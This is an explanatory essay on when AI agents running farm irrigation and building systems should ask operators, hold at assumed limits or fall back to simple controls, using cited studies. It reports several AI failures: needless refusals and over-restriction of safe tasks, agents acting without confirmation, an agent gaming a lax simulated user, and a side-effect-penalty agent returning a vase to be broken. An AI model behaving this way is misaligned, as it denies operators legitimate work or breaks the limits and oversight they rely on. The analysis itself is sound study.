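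The equipment has to stay safe while the agent waits for an answer. This is easy on the farm, because an agent that asks on 10 August has 16 days of licensed water left and can keep irrigating. After that it shuts the valve, since this can be undone and pumping water can't. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar rule that models should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Switching equipment off is not always safe. An agent that is unsure whether it may cut an office's ventilation should leave the fans running while it asks, and a lorry needs somewhere legal to park before its driver can wait for a reply.

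Finally, the agent records the answer in the operator's own words, with the date, the evidence and the period it covers. Agents sometimes summarize a single refusal as a general ban, and an imprecise note could just as easily turn "yes, for this year" into permanent permission.

### What a question is worth

Whether the agent should ask depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose exceeding a cap that still applies would cost the operator £40,000 in fines, legal fees and a lost supply contract. Staying under a cap that no longer applies would cost £9,000 in lost crop. Asking would cost £200, mostly for the operator's time. Given the July email, the agent estimates a 30% chance that the old cap still applies.

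| What the agent does | Old cap applies (30%) | Old cap no longer applies (70%) | Expected avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps until harvest | £40,000 | £0 | £12,000 |
| Holds at 120,000 m³ | £0 | £9,000 | £6,300 |
| Asks and follows the answer | £200 | £200 | £200 |

The table includes only avoidable losses. If the cap applies, the farm loses some of its crop no matter what a law-abiding agent does, so the first column leaves out that loss.

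Asking is by far the best option, and it would still be best if the 30% estimate were badly wrong. With these costs, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the cap applies is between 0.5% and about 98%. An agent that couldn't ask would need a much more accurate estimate, because its best choice switches from pumping to holding at about 18%.

Delay can make holding cheaper than asking. Suppose the farm irrigates with a hired rig, the operator is out of reach, and keeping the rig and its crew on standby until the operator returns costs £8,000. Asking and waiting then costs £8,200, while holding costs £6,300 because the agent can send the rig away and ration the remaining water. If the agent had asked on 10 August, it would probably have had an answer before the rig stood idle.

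As in the off-switch game, the operator's mistakes reduce the value of asking. With these costs, asking is better than holding only if the operator is wrong less than a third of the time.

The figures also cover only the operator's interests, as the points in that game did, so breaking the law counts as an expense. If the crop at risk were worth £400,000, pumping would have a lower expected loss than holding even if the agent were 90% sure the cap applied. An agent that treats the cap as a hard constraint can use these figures to choose between asking and holding, but it should leave out the first row.

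### KnowNo and its guarantee

Using the table requires a probability, but language models are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that decides when to ask without assuming the model's confidence is accurate. It measures how confident the model was in the right answer in past cases and uses those measurements to set a threshold.

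In KnowNo, the model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a score between 0 and 1, and KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, KnowNo shows them to a person, who picks one or stops the task.

To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 past cases and labelled the correct option in each. For every case they calculated 1 − f(correct option), which is large when the model gave the right answer little support. They then sorted these errors from smallest to largest. For N cases and an acceptable failure rate ε, q̂ is the error in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and KnowNo keeps the set

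C = {options y for which f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂}.

With 400 cases and a 10% failure rate, q̂ is the 361st smallest error. If that error is 0.88, the threshold is 0.12. The irrigation agent might then score its options like this:

| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Pump until harvest | 0.55 | Yes |
| B. Stop at 120,000 m³ | 0.30 | Yes |
| C. Halve the daily dose | 0.08 | No |
| D. Water only at night | 0.04 | No |
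| E. An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the agent asks the operator to choose between A and B.

This technique, known as conformal prediction, guarantees that the kept set contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − ε. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401, so it has a 361 in 401 chance, just over 90%, of being no larger than q̂. This holds even if the model is poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, KnowNo still reached its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

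In a harder test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that the person had only partly stated. The researchers set a target success rate of 75% and ran 50 trials. The robot made the correct plan in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked questions. But it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, often enough that a farm manager would probably go back to running the pump by hand.

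### Where the guarantee stops

KnowNo's fifth option, E, partly covers constraints that the agent overlooks. If nobody has told the model about the licence, all four of its suggestions may involve pumping too much, and E is then the correct answer. The guarantee holds if the past cases include enough such oversights and the person labelling them recognised each one. If that person didn't know about the licence either, they would have marked "pump until harvest" as correct, and the agent's threshold would be calibrated to allow illegal pumping.

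The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Pumping decisions are most likely to involve the cap during a drought, but if 5% of decisions fall in a drought, an agent could get every one of those wrong and still meet a 90% target.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because the new case does not come from the same source as the old ones. The kept set can then miss the correct answer more often than promised (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*). A threshold can also become too strict. *Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for controlling the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, set a threshold using short conversations and applied it to long ones. Its limits held in 98.8% of cases against a target of 90%, so the system needlessly rejected work. Adjusting the threshold after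 each new result brought the figure back to 90.0%. But this adjustment needs quick feedback, and a farm may reach its annual cap only once in several years and learn months later whether it broke the licence.

Ren and colleagues state two more conditions. The text given to the model must describe everything relevant in its surroundings, which on the farm would include the licence and any drought notice. The person must also answer correctly.

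### What followed KnowNo

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain which options are valid before it scores them. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, consults a second model when the first is uncertain. It keeps only the options that both models kept and asks a person if more than one is left. On the farm, a second model would help only if it didn't also overlook the licence.

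*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) changed the model itself. Its training penalises a small language model for keeping a second option, but only when the correct option is already in the set, so the model has to include the correct option before it is pushed to narrow the set. In a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes, with a 95% target, this reduced the share of steps that needed help from 12.7% to 9.7% and raised the share of missions completed without any help from 41.2% to 49.8%. The guarantee also held in a smaller grid with cars, cones and fire hydrants, where the system planned 98.1% of 80 missions correctly. However, that change of scene is mild compared with the driest July in 190 years.

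The approach has worked less well on harder tasks. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one clear and one ambiguous, such as "pour it into a mug" when the kitchen has a glass mug and a ceramic one. With KnowNo and two related methods, the simulated robot usually either asked every time or never asked. Telling the model to label its choice "certain" or "uncertain" often gave more accurate results. The models were already old in 2025 (GPT-4 was the strongest), so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

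Their scoring of the tests is still useful. Under it, a robot should ask about personal preferences, which it can't guess, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, since anyone who wants them unwashed will say so. They are more lenient about obvious safety questions. By that standard, an irrigation agent should ask whether the licence has changed but needn't ask whether to obey it.

### Training agents to ask

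Prompting alone doesn't produce good judgement about when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested a small open model on questions about company accounts. Some were ambiguous, such as one about an amount that the table listed for both 2018 and 2019. When the prompt let the model choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training on example dialogues, it never asked.

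They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o playing the user. The agent earned a reward for a correct final answer and two further rewards. One measured how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

A frozen copy of the model supplied both probabilities, so the agent couldn't raise its score by changing the judge. The other reward covered the decision to ask:

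| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The trained agent asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers improved considerably. But only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its requests would have been needless.

Designers can replace the fixed penalty with an adjustable one for each question and let the agent decide whether the answer is worth it. Li, Wu and Meng compare their method with one of this kind by Berant and colleagues (2025), which asked for clarification on 43% of ambiguous questions and 21% of clear ones, although with a different model and test procedure. In the running case, an agent charged £200 for a question would ask, and an agent charged £7,000 would hold without asking. A single charge is too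 crude for a real farm, because a line in the morning report disturbs the operator much less than a telephone call at three in the morning.

Well-designed training can prevent mistakes and save time. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded agents for choosing when to ask and what to ask, and the agents completed more tasks in shorter conversations.

The simulated users are the weak point. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, the simulated user answered any vague question with the next piece of hidden information, so the agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. The researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user. A real operator who has forgotten about the licence would reply "no, that's all", and the agent still wouldn't know about it.

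Training can also teach agents to act without asking. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that some agents trained with imperfect simulated users went on to act without confirmation, and warns that this could harm real people. Training for agents that run physical equipment should include simulated operators who reply two days late, misremember the licence or approve everything.

### How often deployed agents ask

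The best field data come from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Few of these stops resemble a question about a water licence. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The study shows that a deployed agent asks questions, and asks more when the work is harder, but it doesn't show whether the agent would notice an unstated constraint.

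Claude Code is also an unusually favourable setting for asking questions. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user was often still at the keyboard to answer, but our operator may be on a combine harvester until dark. Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Nearly half were software work, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, whereas almost every action that matters for an irrigation agent is irreversible.

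### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many confirmation requests stop reading them. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

Anthropic's data are consistent with this but don't prove it. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it advises against rules that require approval for every action. Watching and stepping in works for code, which people can test and undo, but nobody can watch a pump all night, and a breach of the licence can't be reversed.

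Careless approval can make asking worse than not asking. If our operator approves everything without reading it, the agent pumps whether or not the cap applies, and the expected loss is £12,200, almost twice the cost of holding. If the operator reads some messages and approves the rest unread, asking beats holding only if they read more than about half. An agent that sends 40 trivial questions in July may therefore lead the operator to approve an important one unread in August.

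This is a strong objection to frequent questions, but it has little force when questions are rare and important. The agent can put minor choices in a weekly report and save direct questions for high-stakes actions that are hard to undo. It can also word the question so that the operator can't answer it with a reflexive "yes", for example by asking what date the agency approved the trade.

### Agreeing a scope in advance

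An operator can settle many questions at once before the work begins. Under a rule OpenAI added to its Model Spec in September 2025, the model and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy". It covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects and costs it may cause, and when it must stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, a model booking a trip to London first confirms the dates, the area for the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline.

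The October 2025 edition suggests keeping the scope as a structured record, so that software can enforce it and people can audit it. Filled in for the farm in spring, the suggested fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the farm |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Pump, valve, soil probes, messages to the operator |
| max_cost | £3,000 of electricity |
| latest_time | 31 August, unless the operator confirms a new scope |
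| tool_constraints | No more than 120,000 m³ in the licence year |
| additional_details | Report at 100,000 m³; ask before pumping under a drought notice |

The model must stay within the scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, it must tell the user and ask for approval. Any other agents it uses must accept the same limits.

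The main benefit here comes from filling in the form. "What is the most water I may take this year?" is easy to deal with in April, when no action depends on the answer. The answer turns an unstated constraint into a stated one, which matters because the agents that Lee and colleagues tested broke rules in the user's own instructions far less often than rules in a document. An execution gate can also read the number from the record and enforce it.

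But a scope lists only the limits somebody thought of. An operator who has forgotten the hands-off flow condition will leave it out, and the agent may then assume from the completed form that no other limits exist. The scope also needs a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. Stopping is fine for travel bookings and most pumps, but a building's heating should fall back to a simple thermostat, because switching it off in January could burst the pipes.

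### Operators who don't know, or would rather not

Even an attentive operator may not know the answer. If the Cambridgeshire firm did misunderstand its licences, it would have given an agent the wrong advice in good faith. The agent should therefore ask the operator about facts they would know, such as whether they signed a trade and what the agency wrote back, and consult the licence and the agency about whether an action is legal.

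Only the Environment Agency can lift the cap, so a "yes" from the operator is just fairly weak evidence that it has changed. Suppose an operator who completed the trade would always reply "go ahead", and one who didn't would say the same 40% of the time, out of optimism or worry about the crop. A bare "go ahead" then lowers the chance that the old cap applies from 30% to about 15%. Judged on money alone, the agent should now pump, but it would be breaking the law about one time in seven. The agency's written approval would lower that chance almost to zero, and asking for it costs another £200.

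Some operators would prefer not to be asked, because a message about the cap makes it harder to claim later that they didn't know about it. They might tell the agent to stop sending messages about paperwork, or buy one that never sends them. Suppliers who want to keep these customers have a reason to make their agents ask fewer questions.

If the operator asks for fewer messages, the agent can move the running total and the licensed volume into a routine report, where the operator may ignore them. But an agent told "don't ask me about the licence" still doesn't know whether the trade went through, so the chance that the cap applies is still 30%. The operator has ruled out the £200 option, and the cheapest one left is to hold at 120,000 m³.

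## Conservative defaults: staying inside assumed limits until told otherwise

If the operator refuses to discuss the licence, the agent's only careful choice is to hold at 120,000 m³. An agent with a conservative default would have planned to do this from the start. It treats every plausible limit as real, does the best it can within those limits, and exceeds one only when someone with authority confirms that it no longer applies.

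### Listing the limits and planning within them

The agent starts by listing the limits that might apply. On 10 August its list might look like this:

| Assumed limit | Reason for assuming it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 m³ a year | Licence PDF in the folder | Environment Agency |
| No pumping when the river is low | Many English licences have this condition | Environment Agency |
| £3,000 of electricity | Last year's bill | Operator |

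A confirmation counts only if it comes from whoever is named in the last column, and it should widen the range only as far as it explicitly states. If the agency approves the purchase of 7,000 m³ from the neighbour, the annual cap rises to 127,000 m³, but the low-flow rule stays in place.

The agent then looks for the best plan that satisfies every limit on the list. If it kept the soil at the target, it would use the remaining 8,000 m³ in 16 days and the field would get nothing for the last 14 days. It could instead spread the water over 30 days at about 267 m³ a day, or save more for the stage when drought damages the crop most. All of these plans are allowed, but some will save much more of the crop.

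A controller that works this way has already run real buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system for chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed limits. Ten neural networks predict the energy each combination would use and the temperatures and flows it would produce. The controller discards any combination for which

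m + α × s > u

where m is the average of the ten predictions, s is how much they differ, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the controller is. It usually picks the remaining combination with the best energy score, and occasionally tries another promising one to learn from it.

With α = 1, as in the trials, an irrigation agent whose predictions typically varied by 3,000 m³ would reject a plan that it expected to bring the year's total to 118,000 m³. The agent stays further from the limit when its predictions are less certain.

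The predictions must also extend far enough ahead. Luo and colleagues' networks predicted 15 minutes ahead, but the chillers could not be switched on and off more than once every two hours, so the researchers used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run. An irrigation agent that plans one day at a time would have the same difficulty with an annual cap.

### Pumping or holding at a 10% risk

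A conservative agent still has to decide when a limit has become too doubtful to respect. Suppose the agent can't reach the operator to ask, but it finds an invoice showing that the farm paid the neighbour for the water. The agent now puts the chance that the old cap still applies at 10%, down from 30%. As before, exceeding a cap that applies would cost the operator £40,000, and staying under one that doesn't would cost £9,000 in lost crop.

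One rule is to minimise the expected loss. If p is the chance that the cap applies, the expected loss is £40,000 × p from pumping and £9,000 × (1 − p) from holding. The two are equal when p is 9/49, or 18.4%, so the agent pumps whenever p is lower. Another rule is to reject any plan with more than a 5% chance of breaching the licence.

| Chance the cap applies | Expected loss from pumping | Expected loss from holding | Agent that minimises expected loss | Agent that accepts a 5% chance |
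|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £1,200 | £8,730 | Pumps | Pumps |
| 10% | £4,000 | £8,100 | Pumps | Holds |
| 30% | £12,000 | £6,300 | Holds | Holds |

When the chance of a breach is 10%, the cautious agent holds, even though holding costs the operator about twice as much on average as proceeding. An agent that minimised expected loss would hold at 10% only if it thought a breach would cost at least £81,000. It would switch between holding and proceeding at exactly 5% only if it put that cost at £171,000.

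Only the first agent's threshold depends on the value of the crop. If the crop at risk were worth £90,000 instead of £9,000, the first agent would pump unless it was more than 69% sure that the cap applied, while the second agent's threshold would still be 5%.

A percentage like this needs a time period. Suppose the river gauge is unreliable, and on each of 14 days the agent accepts a 5% chance that the flow is too low to pump legally. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 51%. The designer should therefore set the acceptable risk for the whole season and make the agent divide it among the days.

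### Hard constraint or price

The agent that minimises expected loss treats the penalty for breaking the law as a price. This makes sense for a contract in which the person who breaks a promise compensates the person who relied on it, but it works badly for a river because none of the £40,000 reaches the fish or the farmer downstream. The agent's compliance with the licence also depends on the size of the penalty, and small fines have weakened some models' compliance in tests. If a breach cost the operator £20,000 instead, this agent would keep pumping until the chance that the cap applied reached 31%.

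A designer could add the river's losses to the total, but somebody would have to choose a figure for them. Parliament and the Environment Agency dealt with that problem by limiting the volume, and an agent that weighs the river against the crop reopens a question they already settled.

A hard constraint can be too strict if it rules out every plan with any chance of breaching a limit. The agent can almost never be certain that a limit has been lifted, since even a letter from the agency could be forged. Under such a constraint, it would refuse to pump the extra water whatever confirmation it received.

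A workable version separates doubt about the facts from willingness to break the law. The agent may accept a small chance of being wrong about whether the cap applies, but once it knows the cap applies, it refuses to exceed it, whatever the crop is worth. The acceptable chance can depend on the harm a mistake would cause. A 5% chance may be tolerable for an annual volume limit, but a routing agent that used it for weak bridges could send one lorry in twenty over a bridge that might collapse.

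Laws often contain their own exceptions, which helps answer the objection that a rule no benefit can outweigh would be absurd in an emergency. The Water Resources Act 1991, for example, exempts water taken for firefighting. If a barn is on fire, an agent that has read the Act can pump water onto it without deciding for itself when a fire justifies breaking a licence.

Penalties can also be hard to set for limits that do allow some flexibility. The building managers in the cooling trials could tolerate small breaches of the limits on temperatures and flows, so a penalty for each breach would have been reasonable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from people. A manager can usually say that a building is too warm but not how large the penalty for each extra degree should be.

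### Penalising side effects without a list

The list contains only constraints that somebody thought of. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method that doesn't need one, called attainable utility preservation. The agent loses reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue other aims, compared with doing nothing. Its adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s is

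R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve another aim, i, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that aim as well as it could. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty on a sensible scale.

Suppose the farm also has a reservoir, and the agent can water the field from there or from the brook. The designer gives the agent three other aims, and the table shows how well it could achieve each.

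| Other aim | After doing nothing | After pumping from the brook | After using the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trout in the brook | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Have water stored for spring | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Supply the farm downstream | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Total change | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Penalty when λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If watering the field earns 0.20, pumping from the brook scores −0.05 and using the reservoir scores 0.14, so the agent uses the reservoir, although nobody told it to protect the brook.

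The other aims do not have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and tested the method in five small simulated worlds. In one, a robot could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. In another, it could bump into a person. An ordinary learning agent did both, while the version of the method that planned several steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five worlds. In the crate world, five random aims were enough, probably because a stuck crate would interfere with many possible aims.

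These worlds were far simpler than a farm, and the choice of λ matters a great deal. When λ was above 1, the agents never finished a task that ended the episode, because ending it removed their ability to achieve anything else. A valuable enough crop can also outweigh the penalty.

The method can't detect a purely legal limit either. The last cubic metre allowed under the licence and the first one over it lower the brook by the same amount, so the method penalises them roughly equally. It may help the agent avoid harm that no law forbids, but the agent's list still has to include the licence.

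### When doing nothing causes harm

The formula compares every action with doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour depends on exactly how the comparison is made. One version of their agent compared the world with its starting state. When a pallet was moving towards a person, this agent stopped the pallet, which was not part of its task and counted as interference in the test. Another version compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Turner and colleagues' own method avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

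In their tests, doing nothing never counted as a side effect. If the robot stayed still and the vase fell off the belt and broke, the robot only missed its reward. But real physical systems keep changing when the agent does nothing. If an irrigation valve is open and the agent sends no command, the pump keeps running. If an office's dampers are shut, 40 people keep breathing the same air. Pipes in an unheated building can freeze overnight, and the food in a refrigerated lorry warms up if the cooling unit stops while the lorry waits for instructions.

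The penalty can even discourage the agent from preventing this kind of damage. Suppose the agent's other aims in a building would be worth a total of 20 points if it heats the building through a freezing night, and 5 if it does nothing and the pipes burst. The formula divides the difference of 15 by the 5 points for doing nothing, then multiplies by a λ of 0.67. The resulting penalty is about 2, twice the reward of 1 that Turner and colleagues' agents earned for a whole task. The formula counts keeping the building working as a large side effect because it measures change against the flooded building that would result from doing nothing.

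Written rules for language models can rest on the same assumption. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. That is sensible for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but for a model that controls a boiler, somebody has to decide in advance what inaction means.

### Choosing a safe fallback

A safe fallback is a state the equipment can stay in, without the agent, until a person arrives. To choose one, the designer works out how quickly each kind of harm would develop and whether anyone could undo it. The fallback should run on simple controls, because the agent or its network connection may have failed.

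| Equipment | Doing nothing | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| River pump | Valve may stay open | Close the valve and alert the operator |
| Office ventilation | Dampers may stay shut | Bring in the minimum fresh air for a full office |
| Hot water tank | Water may cool and let bacteria grow | Hold 60 °C with an ordinary thermostat |
| Refrigerated lorry | Cooling may stop | Keep the cooling unit on and park legally |

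Even these choices are safe only in some circumstances. Closing the valve is safe for a field of wheat but could kill seedlings in a hot greenhouse within a day.

A building's existing controller, if it works, is often the best fallback. In the cooling trials, the old rule-based controller took over whenever the new one broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or couldn't find any permitted settings. Staff at Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management system, then had to flip a switch before the new controller could resume.

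*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a language model that controls a simulated five-zone office. Every 15 minutes the model proposes a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone, and ordinary software checks them. Heating setpoints must be between 12 °C and 23.25 °C, cooling setpoints between 23.25 °C and 30 °C, and each zone's heating setpoint must be lower than its cooling setpoint. If any number breaks these rules, or the reply is badly formatted or never arrives, a rule-based controller takes over at once, subject to the same limits. The software then shows the model both its proposal and the settings used, so that it can adjust its next plan.

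The fallback took over in about 0.07% of decisions, or roughly once a fortnight at that pace. The model therefore rarely sent an unusable reply, but the low rate is much weaker evidence about its judgement, because a plan to let an occupied office cool to 12 °C in January would pass every check.

A fallback can also perform worse than the agent it replaces. Bhatt and colleagues compared the language model with a fixed seasonal schedule running on its own. In a simulated Chicago January, occupied rooms were outside the comfort range 62% of the time under the schedule and 5% of the time under the language model. In an Arizona June, the schedule was slightly better, at 8% compared with 10%. The January loss of comfort is acceptable for an hour while someone fixes a fault, but not for a whole winter.

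### OpenAI's rule on irreversible side effects

The October 2025 Model Spec tells models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action in proportion to its purpose. When a user's goals are unclear, a model should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. If it can't resolve the doubt, it should make assumptions acceptable in any plausible scenario.

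The rule suggests precautions before any irreversible step, such as backing up the current state, doing a dry run and recording how to reverse the action. In one of its examples, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead. An agent that pumps river water has no equivalent to archiving, but it can do a dry run by adding up the season's planned pumping before it opens the valve.

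The rule doesn't always favour holding back, because crop losses can be permanent too. If the agent closes the valve on 25 August, it can reopen it the next day with little harm. But after a fortnight without water, much of the crop may be lost. The agent should therefore tell the operator how long the valve can stay closed before the damage becomes irreversible.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the model has a duty to obey the law, but should weigh side effects against finishing the task quickly and well. The licence is therefore a hard constraint, while the agent can weigh lawful harm to the trout against completing its task.

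According to the list of changes quoted by Mowshowitz, the October 2026 edition moved the section on side effects from OpenAI's top level of authority to the level that users can explicitly override. An operator can therefore switch off that protection by saying "don't worry about the trout", but the duty to obey the law stays at the top level. The practical difference may be small, since users could already approve side effects when they agreed on a scope of work.

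A related rule that is still at the top level requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, because it makes little sense to treat only the side effects as real. On the farm, the main danger is the pumping itself, and an agent that wrongly thought the river was simulated could empty it while following its instructions.

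### Training with a rising penalty

Developers can also build a limit into a policy through constrained reinforcement learning. The policy earns its usual reward, minus a multiplier times the amount by which it exceeds the limit:

maximise E[R − μ × e], where e = max(W − 120,000, 0).

R is the value of the crop, W is the year's water use in cubic metres, e is the excess, and μ is the multiplier. After each round of training, the software raises the multiplier in proportion to the excess:

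new μ = old μ + η × e.

The step size, η, controls how fast the multiplier rises. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and rises by 5p for every 1,000 m³ of excess. In a dry season, the extra 7,000 m³ is worth £9,000 to the farm, or about £1.29 per cubic metre.

| Training round | Multiplier (£ per m³) | Water pumped over the cap (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 7,000 |
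| 4 | 1.05 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0 |

In this simplified version, the policy finds its best response in every round. By round 5, the penalty for extra water exceeds the policy's gain from it, so the policy stops at the cap. If the crop doubled in value and training continued, the policy would start over-pumping again, and the multiplier would rise until the over-pumping stopped. A fixed penalty would not adjust in this way. For comparison with their own system, Bhatt and colleagues trained a policy with fixed weights for comfort and energy. In the Chicago January test, it used less energy than any other controller but left occupied rooms outside the comfort range 31% of the time.

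The excess has to be counted separately for each year. Many versions of the method limit only the average, so they would allow a farm to use 125,000 m³ one year and 115,000 m³ the next, which averages 120,000 m³ but breaks its licence in the first year. Training should also take place in a simulator, because the policy in the table over-pumps for four rounds before it learns to stop.

To learn the "until told otherwise" part, the policy needs some seasons in which the folder contains the agency's approval and the software counts only water above 127,000 m³. To learn whose approval can raise the cap, it also needs seasons in which the folder contains only an email from the operator hoping for a higher cap, and the cap stays at 120,000 m³.

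The software must also be able to measure the quantity being limited. A flow meter can measure the annual volume, and a river gauge can show when the flow is too low. For Legionella, the developer would have to use water temperature as a proxy. Developers also can't attach a multiplier to a constraint they haven't thought of. Similarly, Turner and colleagues note that methods from safe reinforcement learning, a field that tries to prevent irrecoverable mistakes during training, can still produce arbitrarily bad behaviour if the objective is wrong.

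### The commercial cooling trials

The trials by Luo and colleagues show what happens when people try to write every limit down. DeepMind and Google ran them with Trane on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, with the new and old controllers running on alternate days. When the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, the new controller had used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

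The controller checked each possible action against the list instead of using a rising multiplier, because the researchers thought that training a policy to respect so many interacting limits would need careful tuning. The list contained 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. One limit, on a single temperature, depended on six other values, some of which could change over time.

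The building managers had never needed to express their limits in this form. They could easily tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but found it very difficult to list every constraint beforehand. Luo and colleagues wrote the list with Trane and the managers before the trials, making it as complete as their combined knowledge allowed.

The problems Luo and colleagues report afterwards came mostly from constraints that were too strict. Sometimes the constraints conflicted, so no settings satisfied all of them and the old controller had to take over. At other times the researchers noticed that the old controller was using settings the new one was not allowed to use. They worked with Trane to fix or relax those constraints. They do not name any constraint that the managers had forgotten and discovered while the system was running.

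This is weak evidence that the list was complete. Breaking an unlisted limit would not trigger an automatic alarm, and two three-month trials could easily miss a rare problem. As another safeguard, either the researchers or Trane could switch off the new controller if its choices made them uncomfortable, without first stating a rule. This lets an experienced manager act on an unwritten constraint, as long as the manager is watching.

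### What over-restriction costs

Needless caution can cost more than the breaches it prevents. Suppose 400 farms are in our operator's position, each with a 10% chance that the old cap still applies. If every agent stays within the cap, about 360 farms needlessly lose £9,000 of crop each, or £3.24 million in total. About 40 farms avoid a breach, which saves them £1.6 million and keeps 280,000 m³ of water in the river. A society might reasonably accept that exchange, but the farmers who lose their crops will still see it as a cost.

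Assumed limits also add up. An agent might avoid watering by day because gardening advice warns about evaporation, and avoid it at night because the pump could disturb the neighbours. Each rule seems harmless, but together they leave no time to water the field. Current models already restrict many safe tasks in tests, and telling them to assume every plausible limit could make them much more restrictive. A designer can reduce the problem by requiring evidence from the site or the law before the agent adopts a limit.

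A limit in the wrong place can waste energy without making anything safer. In the cooling trials, the water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). The thermometers in the chillers read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so the controller learned that it could set a chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. If the managers had capped the chiller's setting at 45 °F, the plant would have made the water colder than necessary.

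The most persistent harm comes from limits that nobody relaxes. Pumping too much shows up on the meter, but watering too little only makes the harvest slightly poorer, and people blame that on the weather. Suppose the Environment Agency raises the farm's licence to 140,000 m³ next year and the letter goes to the accountant. The agent could stay at 120,000 m³ for years, because keeping under the old limit gives it no evidence that the limit has changed.

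Luo and colleagues found a related problem in the old cooling controller's records. The controller had kept many settings the same, so networks trained on its data often learned to ignore them. The new controller produced more useful data because it tried different settings. A building manager can allow small experiments with a comfort limit in the same way, but the farm can't test its licence by breaking it, so the agent has to get its evidence from the agency.

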